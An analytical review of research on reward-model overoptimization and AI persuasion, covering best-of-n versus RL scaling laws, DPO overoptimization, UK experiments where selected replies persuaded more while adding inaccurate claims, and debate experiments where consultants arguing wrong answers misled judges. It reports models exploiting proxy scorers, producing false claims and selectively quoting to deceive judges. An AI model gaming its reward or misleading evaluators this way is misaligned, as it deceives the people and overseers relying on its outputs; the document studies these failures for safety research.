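Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n drafts outscores a fresh draft from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 92 percent at n = 12 and 99.9 percent at n = 1,000. Most of the increase in win rate comes from the first few drafts, although the score margin can keep growing.

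### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL can't be used to compare how hard the two methods optimize. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps without a KL penalty, and it reached a much higher value than best-of-n's before the gold reward fell.

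Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same difference between the methods with human judges. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward-model score, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, even though PPO had moved further from the original model. The study's final 6.7-billion-parameter model had moved a KL of 14 nats, and by the formula, best-of-n would need more than three million drafts to move that far. Yet the model was not overoptimized in any obvious way. Labellers preferred its summaries to the posts' original ones, and rated them above those of a baseline trained without human feedback for accuracy, coverage and coherence.

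PPO's larger KL does not come from the goal that RL pursues. For a fixed scorer, a model gets the highest possible average score at a given KL if each text's original probability is multiplied by

exp(r/λ)

and the results are rescaled to add up to 1, where r is the text's score and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, compares best-of-n with this ideal RL solution. At equal KL, best-of-n cannot achieve a higher average proxy score than the ideal. If PPO does worse than best-of-n, it must have spent some of its KL on changes that did little for the score.

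When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, RL and best-of-n still differed. RL at first needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but RL, which can optimize the proxy further, later peaked at a higher gold reward. This counts against treating best-of-n as the safe method and RL as the harmful one, as either can be on the rising or the falling side of its curve.

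### What moves the peak

Better reward models delay the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxies grew, for both methods. For RL, the same a worked for every proxy size, so b alone accounted for the differences.

Small changes in b shift the peak much more for RL than for best-of-n, because the RL peak depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the RL peak from about 7 nats to 20, and the best-of-n peak from 1.0 nats to 1.6. If the RL formula is fitted to the early part of a training run, a slight error in b could put the predicted peak far from the actual one.

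More training data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less than one might expect. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion, the answers started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. They tried only these two sizes, so the result may not hold for today's much larger models.

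Collecting fresh labels during training should also help. If a developer divides a training run into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gold reward becomes

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The extra gain is b d log k. Setting the slope to zero again shows that the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. This growth can't continue forever, and the researchers, who did not test the formula, say it must fail beyond some number of rounds.

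### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the model settle at a smaller KL but did not change the gold reward at any given KL. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

Lambert instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. This conflicts with the early-stopping view, for which the experimental evidence is narrow. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with only one size of language model and one size of reward model, and they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the model can change at each step, which seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

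A simpler problem with relying on KL for persuasion is that it barely restricts common tricks. Suppose a share p of the original model's letters contains a certain trick. A model that writes only letters with the trick, and otherwise changes nothing, has a KL divergence of log(1/p). This is 6.9 nats if the trick appears in one letter in a thousand, but only 1.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-12, if it appears in one in five. A KL limit can stop a model from using a rare trick in every letter, but it restricts rare but excellent arguments just as much.

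### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model. They train the language model directly on comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Since the model is never trained against a separate scorer, one might expect it to have nothing to overoptimize.

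Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method and model size, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. This win rate rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. With loose constraints, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

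The hump is common but not inevitable across the training strengths researchers have tried. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports a DPO variant that avoided the decline even with a weak constraint, because it kept the model closer to its starting point.

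Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that very different models can fit the same comparisons equally well. In their small example with three possible answers, A, B and C, A beats B in one comparison and loses to B in the other. DPO's loss is the same for a model that writes A and B half the time each and for one that always writes C, even though C was never compared with anything. Real data covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability onto answers that the comparisons don't include.

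The 2022 RL formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The results therefore support the finding that win rates rise and then fall more firmly than they support either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked how well an answer's length predicted the change in its probability due to training. Length predicted more of the change in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. They suggest that models with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint rely on simple features such as length.

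This is some evidence against the claim that weak optimization mostly rewards better arguments. It suggests that a model trained on comparisons may first learn to write more. Longer summaries can be better because they cover more of a post, so length is not always an exploit. The hump also remained after correcting for length, so the models later exploited more than length.

### How much selection the data can support

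The 2022 formulas give gold reward as a function of KL for a given reward model. They are less helpful for predicting how much further one can optimize with more data, because Gao and colleagues found no clean pattern in how a and b changed with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues related performance to the number of comparisons in September 2026 with the bound already described, in which achievable performance grows roughly as √min{log M, K} for M comparisons and a KL budget of K.

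Their experiment followed the 2022 design with newer and larger models. They used Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model for the gold scores and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and tried many values of n up to 8,192, which corresponds to about 8 nats. For each amount of training data, they took the highest average gold reward across the values of n.

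For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, and log M explained 99.0 percent. A straight line in M explained only 57 percent, so returns to data clearly diminish. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M for this proxy. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

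Adding comparisons brings steeply diminishing returns. If every response could answer every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical ceiling by only about 37 percent. More realistically, suppose a campaign has 5,000 comparisons and one response in a hundred suits any given prompt. The two limits in the formula then meet at about 4.6 nats, or best-of-270, so the data could support far more than twelve drafts. The main difficulty in practice would be estimating what share of responses suits a given prompt.

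In both the new law and the 2022 formulas, gains initially grow with √K. Later, the new law levels off while the 2022 curves fall. This apparent disagreement arises mainly because the two describe different things. Aouad and colleagues describe the height of the peak, and they found each peak by checking the gold scores. A developer normally cannot do this, so someone who chose n without those scores could still overshoot the peak.

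Their proof that the ceiling is reachable also rules out the fall by assumption. The proxy scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons, and choosing responses with higher expected quality never lowers average quality. Real reward models have errors that this proxy lacks. The law gives a useful limit on how much selection can improve quality, but it doesn't predict how much harm too much selection does.

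It also hasn't been tested on trained models. To imitate RL, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers using the exponential formula for the ideal solution. This gave nearly the same results as best-of-n, unsurprisingly, since both methods chose from the same answers. Reweighting can't reveal exploits that a model would only learn to write during training.

### Applying the curves to persuasion

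If the congestion campaign plotted these curves for its own letters, the proxy would be the shift in agreement that its reward model predicts, and the gold reward would be the shift that residents report. If the gold curve fell, the letters would be getting less persuasive. The campaign might be sending long, repetitive letters that the reward model scores highly but residents don't finish.

That would be a failure for the campaign, but not manipulation. The asthma letter belongs on the rising part of the curve because it actually shifts beliefs.

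In the earlier calculation, 1 percent of drafts contain an exploit that adds 3 points to the score. If those points reflect real belief shift, the reward model has made no error, and the gold reward rises with every increase in n. In that case there is no overoptimization, yet 96 percent of the winning letters contain the exploit at n = 1,000.

The peak of a persuasion curve marks the point where the letters persuade most, which is where a campaign would want to stop. It does not mark the boundary between honest and dishonest letters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies combining several reward models so that one model's quirks have less influence. That should narrow the scorer gap but leave the argument gap unchanged.

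Gao and colleagues left out mismatches between labels and what people really want. They also did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. This warning matters for persuasion because the whole task is to influence the judge.

Overoptimized models in these experiments produce text that looks more like bad writing than deception. Stiennon and colleagues describe their overoptimized summaries as long, low in quality and full of oddities, though still roughly faithful to the post. One of their smaller reward models also rewarded a pointless addition that would only puzzle a reader. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, it scored about two-thirds of the summaries higher after the researchers added "What should I do?" to them.

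This is only weak evidence that strong optimization for persuasion would be harmless, because summaries are easy to check. A labeller who suspects an invented detail can check it against the post, but a resident who reads about a study of 40 cities has no such source at hand, so a false claim is more likely to earn a reward. Stiennon and colleagues warned that malicious actors could use their method to make models more persuasive and manipulative.

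Even as a guide to the scorer gap, only the general shape of the curves carries over to persuasion. Both formulas eventually predict an unlimited loss, which can't be right for belief shift because it is bounded. The values of a and b for persuasion are also unknown. One reader's change of mind is a noisy signal, and a reward model trained on it may be less reliable than one trained on clean comparisons. Aouad and colleagues found that their pattern held when noise had reversed about a third of the labels, but those labels came from a single consistent scorer, while residents differ from one another.

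If the reward model is unreliable enough, picking the best of even a dozen drafts could go past the peak. The curves can't show whether this happens with real audiences, but researchers can test it by measuring people's beliefs after best-of-12 or best-of-20 selection.

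## Experiments with people: choosing the best of 12 or 20 replies

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a test of this kind with British adults in the spring of 2025. Some participants argued about politics with a model that sent them the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies, while others argued with the same model without this selection. The researchers measured how much opinions changed and checked the models' factual claims, so the results are relevant to both the argument gap and the scorer gap.

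The researchers trained the reward model on conversations from an earlier study. They cut each conversation off at several points and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings, which helped prevent overfitting.

In the later experiments, each participant was randomly assigned one of 697 political positions and rated three statements about it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for the position over two to ten turns, and the participant rated the statements again. In the selection arms, the reward model chose each reply from a new batch of candidates. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about harmless topics such as dogs or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between people who heard the political arguments and people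 in the control group, so it excludes any drift from answering the same questions twice.

Study 2 used 12 candidate replies and two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model with selection, with supervised fine-tuning, with both, and with neither. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts, in this case 9,270 conversations from the earlier study in which participants had moved further than expected. The researchers also tried selection, without fine-tuning, on three closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5). Study 3 used 20 candidates and only closed models: GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o.

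### How much selection a conversation adds up to

Choosing among a dozen candidates is mild selection for a single reply, at about 1.6 nats of KL divergence. But these models selected again at every turn, and the divergences add up. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages, each given what came before. Selection changes how the model replies but not how a participant responds to a given reply, so the participants' terms cancel, which leaves

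D_KL(conversation) = T × (log n − (n − 1)/n)

where T is the average number of selected replies.

Conversations averaged about seven turns across the studies. Seven choices among 12 candidates come to 11.0 nats, and a single choice would need about 160,000 candidates to match that. But participants in the selection arms wrote fewer than seven messages on average, between 4.2 and 5.1 with the Llama models and between 5.3 and 5.9 in study 3. Each message triggered one selection, so the totals were 6.6 to 8.0 nats for the Llama models and 10.8 to 12.1 nats in study 3.

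I wouldn't treat this as equivalent to 11 nats of optimization applied to one letter, because selection can still make any given text within a reply at most 12 times as likely. If a trick appears in one reply in a thousand, about 0.7 percent of seven-reply conversations contain it without selection, and at most 8 percent do with it. The larger total matters for patterns that run through several replies. If a model cites an invented study in one reply and builds on it in the next, selection can make that sequence up to 144 times as likely, provided the reward model favours both steps.

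### What selection changed

The table gives the average effect of each method compared with leaving it out. The last column is agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot", on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of accurate claims (points) | Felt they learned a lot (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection from 12, Llama models | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 | +3.28 |
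| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.89 | +1.24 |
| Selection from 12, closed models | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | −1.20 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Selection from 20, closed models | +0.80 | +0.32 (borderline) | −0.30 (not significant) | +0.80 |

Picking the best of 12 replies made both Llama models more persuasive. Without selection or fine-tuning, the smaller model moved people by 5.9 points relative to the control group. Selection alone raised this to 9.0 points, a gain of 51 percent, and raised the larger model's effect from 7.6 to 9.8. Selection helped about as much with fine-tuning as without it. The smaller model became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but only with a fine-tuned GPT-4o choosing its replies.

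These gains were measured from people's own reports, so the reward model did pick more persuasive replies. If participants who dropped out are counted as unmoved, the gain for the Llama models only falls from 2.32 to 2.22 points. It is unknown whether the extra shift lasts. In the earlier study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, but its replies were not selected from multiple candidates.

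The results don't trace a curve like those of Gao and colleagues, because no model was tested at several values of n in the same study. For Llama, best-of-12 beat no selection, which rules out overoptimization severe enough to erase the gain, but best-of-4 might have done better still. Two models appeared in both studies. Selection changed GPT-4.5's effect by 0.1 points with 12 candidates and 1.3 with 20, and the August 2024 GPT-4o's by −0.2 and 0.3. Study 2 had fewer than 700 participants in each of these arms, too few to tell whether choosing from 20 worked better than choosing from 12.

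### Why selection did less for closed models

Study 2 is too imprecise to rule out an effect of selection on closed models. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect in that study runs from −1.05 to 0.88 points, which includes the 0.80 found in study 3. Study 3 had more than four times as many participants in these arms. The effect still seems well below the 2.32 points for the Llama models.

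Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that closed models may produce more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose between. If all 12 candidates make roughly the same points in roughly the same order, the best of them is hardly better than the average. In the normal model of quality plus independent noise, the expected gain from the best of n is

e_n × σ_X² / √(σ_X² + σ_Z²)

where σ_X is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates, σ_Z is the standard deviation of the scorer's error, and e_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, about 1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20.

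Less variety reduces the gain in two ways: the candidates lie closer together, and the scorer's errors therefore decide more of the choices. With both standard deviations at 1, the best of 12 gains 1.15. If σ_X falls to 0.5, the gain falls to 0.36. Going from 12 candidates to 20 raises it only to 0.42, and recovering the full 1.15 would take about five million candidates.

The study 3 figures give little support to another possible explanation, that closed models were already close to the limit of how much people can be persuaded. Selection added most to the two models that were already the most persuasive, GPT-4.5 (from 10.5 to 11.8 points) and the March 2025 GPT-4o (from 11.8 to 12.7), and least to the August 2024 GPT-4o. These comparisons are noisy, but if models were near a limit, selection should have added least to the most persuasive ones.

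The experiments also limited the variety of replies by design. Each conversation had a prompt with fixed instructions, and the reward model chose only among replies to that prompt, so it could not switch from storytelling to statistics when statistics would have worked better. The researchers therefore consider their estimates a likely lower bound on the effect selection can have.

### Better information or the appearance of evidence

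The paper attributes much of AI persuasion to information. Most conversations used one of eight prompts. The most persuasive prompt told the model to present facts and evidence, and it beat a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.29 points. Storytelling did no better or worse than the plain instruction. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse, as did "deep canvassing", which begins by drawing out the participant's own views. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

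Selection also raised the number of claims. The reward model may have been choosing more informative arguments, or just replies that looked well supported, whether or not the evidence was sound.

Selection added both accurate and inaccurate claims. If a Llama conversation without selection had 4.5 claims, 75 percent of them accurate (roughly the averages in study 2), selection would have added about 0.7 accurate claims and 0.4 inaccurate ones, so about 64 percent of the added claims would be accurate. The winning replies were more persuasive and contained a larger share of false claims, which is evidence against the idea that weak selection mostly rewards better arguments. But the accurate share fell by only about 2 points, and participants also heard more true claims than before.

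At 0.30 points each, the 1.15 extra claims account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added, or 15 percent. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, but those conditions include different models and prompts, which changed the number of claims far more than selection did. Most of what the reward model rewarded in the Llama replies must have been something else. It could have been better-chosen facts, closer attention to what the participant had just written, a friendlier tone, or some trick that counting claims would miss.

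### Do false claims persuade as well as true ones?

If participants responded only to the appearance of evidence, a false claim should persuade as well as a true one, since few people check facts in the middle of a conversation. The researchers looked at this by relating the average opinion change in each experimental condition to its average number of claims and of inaccurate claims. From their coefficients one can work out how much persuasion went with one more claim of each kind:

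| Data | One more accurate claim | One more inaccurate claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier study, first conversation | +1.21 | −2.24 |
| Earlier study, second conversation | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| Study 2 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Study 3 | +0.31 | +0.01 |

Inaccurate claims did worse in every row, and the difference is statistically significant in the first and last. This supports the interpretation that selection rewards real information.

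However, nobody randomized the number of false claims, and weak models make more of them. In the earlier study, the smallest model got 40 percent of its claims right and moved people by 1.2 points, while the August 2024 GPT-4o got 85 percent right and moved them by 8.4. The smallest model was probably unpersuasive for many reasons besides its errors, so −2.24 is an implausible estimate of the effect of a single false claim.

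In study 3, with the prompts that didn't ask for facts, Grok-3 made about 10 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 GPT-4o, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 16 points lower. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been 3 points more persuasive, but the difference was 0.5 points and not significant. With the facts prompt, it made about 24 more claims than GPT-4o and its accurate share was about 40 points lower, but it was only about 1.4 points more persuasive. Adding evidence-like claims therefore isn't enough to make a model much more persuasive. This doesn't show that participants noticed the errors, as they may have just got tired of reading figures.

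In Study 2, the researchers also tried to test the effect of falsehood directly. They told the 405-billion-parameter Llama to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary facts prompt. The fabricating version was 0.73 points less persuasive, with a confidence interval from −1.74 to 0.28. They take this as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it.

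I think this arm shows less than it seems to, because the instruction hardly changed the model's behaviour. The accurate share fell by only 2.5 points. If conversations contained about nine claims, the study 2 average under the facts prompt, that is one extra false claim in every four or five conversations. The change is so small that the top of the confidence interval would still allow a false claim to be worth 1.2 points more than a true one, which is four times the usual value of a claim. The result does show that telling a model to make things up is not an easy way to make it more persuasive. It doesn't show whether a well-chosen invention persuades better than a true statement, which is what matters for selection, because a reward model keeps only the inventions it predicts will work.

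### Why fine-tuning improved accuracy but not persuasion

Fine-tuning on successful conversations, by contrast, raised the accurate share by 4.89 points, more than twice as much as selection lowered it, but produced no reliable gain in persuasion. This could suggest that accuracy does not help to persuade people.

That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. In the illustrative conversation with 4.5 claims, fine-tuning would add about 0.6 accurate claims and remove 0.1 inaccurate ones. Based on the study 2 coefficients, those changes would account for about 0.25 points, almost exactly the 0.26 that the researchers observed. The experiment can't distinguish an effect that small from zero.

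In this comparison, the plain and selection-only Llama models received one of the eight persuasion prompts, but the fine-tuned ones did not. Part of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from the lack of a prompt, since some of the prompts pushed models to make more claims. The measured effect of selection doesn't have this problem, because the researchers compared models with and without it under the same conditions.

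Fine-tuning also relied on selection, but with a much noisier score. After excluding weaker models, the researchers kept the quarter of conversations in which the participant's opinion had moved furthest beyond what a statistical model predicted. How much one person's opinion changes depends mostly on that person. Suppose persuasiveness varies across conversations with a standard deviation of 3 points, and everything else about a participant adds noise with a standard deviation of 15. The top quarter would then be about 19 points above average, but less than 1 of those points would come from the conversation itself. A model trained on these examples would mostly be imitating ordinary conversations with people who happened to be receptive. The reward model learned from the same kind of data, but it could average over thousands of participants.

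### Running out of reliable facts

*How do AI models persuade?* suggests one explanation for the loss of accuracy. It is a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which carried out the study with several universities. As models put more information into their replies, they may run out of facts they know reliably and start to produce weaker material. AISI presents this as a possibility for future research, and stresses that the findings don't imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones.

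This resembles the argument that a writer eventually runs out of good reasons for a congestion charge but can always invent more. Here, though, the limit is how many facts a model can reliably recall, and many more may exist. A model that could look things up might make many more claims before its accuracy suffered.

The results with the facts prompt fit this explanation well. Under that prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than twice as many claims, and the share that were accurate fell by 16 percentage points. The August 2024 version added only about 8 claims, and its accurate share fell by about 5 points.

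This explanation fits selection less well. Going from about four or five claims to between five and six is unlikely to exhaust what a Llama model knows about the health service or immigration. In study 2, conversations averaged about nine claims under the facts prompt, compared with 3.4 under the plain instruction. The larger Llama still got roughly 75 percent of its claims right under the facts prompt, not far below its 77 percent across all eight prompts.

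A more likely explanation for the Llama result is that the reward model gives higher scores to specific, striking claims, though I know of no test of this. "Waiting lists fell by 31 percent in two years" is more impressive than "waiting lists fell", but it is also easier to get wrong. Selection could therefore lower accuracy even if the number of claims stayed the same. Fact-checking the losing candidates as well as the winners would settle this. Both come from the same model at the same point in the same conversation, so if the winners were less accurate than losers with as many claims, selection would be the cause.

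### Selecting among models and prompts

The paper also uses another kind of selection, from much more varied material. The researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, personalization and training would persuade most, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion, out of roughly 70,000. To avoid inflating the result, they made each prediction from data that excluded that conversation.

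These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.5 claims rather than 5.6, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate rather than 16 percent. On those figures, the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose more than sevenfold, from about 0.9 to 6.8, while the number of accurate ones roughly tripled, from about 4.7 to 15.8.

Keeping 500 of 70,000 conversations amounts to about 4.9 nats of selection, less than the 6.6 to 8.0 nats used in choosing replies with the Llama models. Yet it raised persuasion by 6.5 points instead of 2.3, and accuracy fell much more. The variety of the pool explains the difference. Replies to a single prompt resemble one another, while a pool that includes different models and prompts contains some conversations with hardly any claims and others with dozens. A campaign that generated its twelve letters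 from twelve different prompts would also have a more varied pool, and could expect larger gains in persuasion and probably more false claims, even though n was still 12.

The largest effect of training in these experiments came from the new post-training OpenAI gave GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its accurate share was 12.5 points lower. That is 3.6 points of accuracy lost for each point of persuasion gained, compared with about 1 for selection in the Llama models. One would expect this if harder optimization reduced accuracy more, but OpenAI has not disclosed what the training rewarded, so the comparison can't show that optimization strength was the cause.

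## Debate experiments in which the right answer is known

Political questions rarely have an agreed right answer, so the British experiments could show that selection changed people's minds but not whether it left them better informed. Debate experiments use questions with known answers. Researchers optimize arguments for the correct answer and for a wrong one in the same way, then see which side gains more with a judge. Selection should help the correct side more if it mostly favors good arguments, since that side has more of them, but should help the wrong side at least as much if it mostly favors tricks.

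Much of this work builds on an experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which tested whether a judge can supervise a model that knows more than it does. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the models could read the story, not the judge. A simple program checked the models' quotations against the story and labelled each one verified or unverified.

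The experiment had two main formats. In debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They wrote at the same time, so each saw only what the other had written in earlier rounds. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. Both formats had a 900-word limit.

### How much selection improved the debaters

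Khan and colleagues used best-of-n with 4, 8, 16 and 32 drafts. GPT-4-Turbo read each draft without seeing the story, and the draft that made it most confident in the debater's answer was chosen. They also tried critique-and-refinement. A second model that had read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft.

In a tournament, 20 versions of four language models argued both sides of 291 questions. The table shows how often a version that chose from more drafts beat a version of the same model that chose from fewer.

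| Model and number of drafts | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 against 1 | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 against 1 | 60% | 59% | 55% |
| Claude 2.1, 16 against 4 | 56% | 52% | 55% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 against 4 | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 against 16 | 50% | 49% | 50% |

Selection helped the weakest of these models most, much as it helped the Llama models more than the closed ones in the British experiments. Going from 16 drafts to 32 did not help GPT-4-Turbo, possibly because the researchers also made its drafts more random. Critique-and-refinement was less effective, and with 16 critiques GPT-4-Turbo won only 50 percent of its debates against its plain version.

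The gains were usually largest when GPT-4-Turbo, which had chosen the drafts, was also the judge. A scorer gap may explain part of this, since a draft that suits one model may not suit another. But the other two judges were also weaker, and weak judges are worse at telling any two debaters apart.

### Selection with an opponent

To compare all 20 versions, the researchers gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

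1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

They also calculated separate ratings for arguing for the correct answer and for the wrong one. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, the judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating.

When GPT-4-Turbo chose from 16 drafts, the best model judge was right 76 percent of the time in debate, compared with 48 percent when it answered without reading any arguments. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time in debate and 60 percent without arguments.

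This is some of the best evidence for the weak-selection claim. However, most of the variation in ratings came from differences between the underlying models, so the trend partly shows that more capable models have more useful debates. In the best-of-n results alone, accuracy still rose with the debater's skill.

The experiments with human judges did not test the effect of n separately. People were less accurate when they judged two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 choosing from 4 drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16, but those debaters were also different models. By their ratings, 79 and −60, Claude should have beaten GPT-3.5 about 69 percent of the time. Yet human judges were about equally accurate with both, which suggests that people and models don't find the same arguments persuasive.

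### Selection without an opponent

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the consultants chose from more drafts. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts, the model judge was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Human judges were right 78 percent of the time.

Because the consultant argues for the correct answer in half of cases, the judge's accuracy is

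accuracy = ½ + (w_c − w_i)/2

where w_c is how often the judge agrees with a consultant who has the correct answer, and w_i is how often the judge agrees with one who has the wrong answer. Selection raised w_i more than w_c. Sixteen drafts amount to only about 1.8 nats of KL divergence per argument, so even weak selection can favour misleading arguments when nobody answers them.

However, the wrong side could have gained from selection without finding lies that were better than the truth. Models defending a wrong answer often conceded, even though they were instructed not to. Best-of-n discards such drafts, which would help the wrong side even if the remaining drafts were no more deceptive than before. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback has already made models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so the wrong side has more room to improve.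 They add that selection may also let a model explore deceptive approaches.

The judge also agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). If a judge agrees with consultants a fraction W of the time overall, and W is above one half, its accuracy can be at most 1.5 − W, which is 60 percent at 90 percent agreement. Consultants with the correct answer were already winning nearly every time, so any further increase in the overall win rate had to come mostly from consultants arguing for the wrong answer.

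### Why an opponent makes a difference

A simple model shows how the same trick can mislead a judge in consultancy but make no difference in debate. Suppose the judge gives each argument a score. Scores have a standard deviation of 1, and average 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. The judge believes a consultant whose argument scores above 0, and in a debate picks the side with the higher score. The trick raises every argument's score by the same amount.

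| Value of the trick | Judge agrees with a correct consultant | Judge agrees with a wrong consultant | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 1 | 93% | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 99% | 93% | 53% | 76% |

In debate, a persuasive trick that both sides use cancels out. Selecting for persuasiveness can then change the judge's accuracy only through features that help one side more than the other, such as quotations from a story that supports the correct answer.

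This protects the judge but doesn't stop optimization from rewarding the trick. A debater who uses the trick still beats one who doesn't, unless the opponent's argument makes it less effective.

In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the opponent had little influence on which drafts were chosen. Because both debaters wrote at the same time, GPT-4-Turbo scored each draft next to a placeholder in which the opponent only claimed to be right. The model saw real opposing arguments only from earlier rounds, so in the first round it scored a debater's drafts in much the same way as a consultant's. The opposite trends in accuracy in debate and consultancy therefore probably had more to do with what the judge read than with how the drafts were selected.

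### Real quotations and missing ones

Selection did improve the arguments in one way, since debaters that used best-of-n or critique-and-refinement included more verified quotations on average for every underlying model. Weaker debaters used more fake quotations.

The quotation checker probably had a lot to do with this. Its labels let GPT-4-Turbo recognize invented quotations when scoring drafts. Under an early version of its instructions, the judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions before it used the labels. When the judge saw only the models' own arguments, without quotations, accuracy fell in both formats because lying became easier. The judge did best when it saw only quotations.

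The researchers' model judges preferred longer arguments, even when these were of lower quality, so the researchers generally rejected debaters' arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words. A campaign that used such a judge to select letters, with no word limit, would probably get long letters.

A verified quotation can still mislead. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates, and the researchers read all 161 of these cases to find out why. In 74 percent of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that disproved it, which would not show up in a count of fabrications. In debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. The most common cause of the debate errors,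 present in 67 percent of them, was that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

### Training models to win debates

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters instead of selecting among their drafts. They used the same reading test and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The training went as follows:

1. The model learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo.
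2. It then debated copies of itself over two turns. At each turn, one side wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. The judge's final confidence in that side gave each version a score.
4. A variant of DPO made the better version more likely, and took into account how much better it was.

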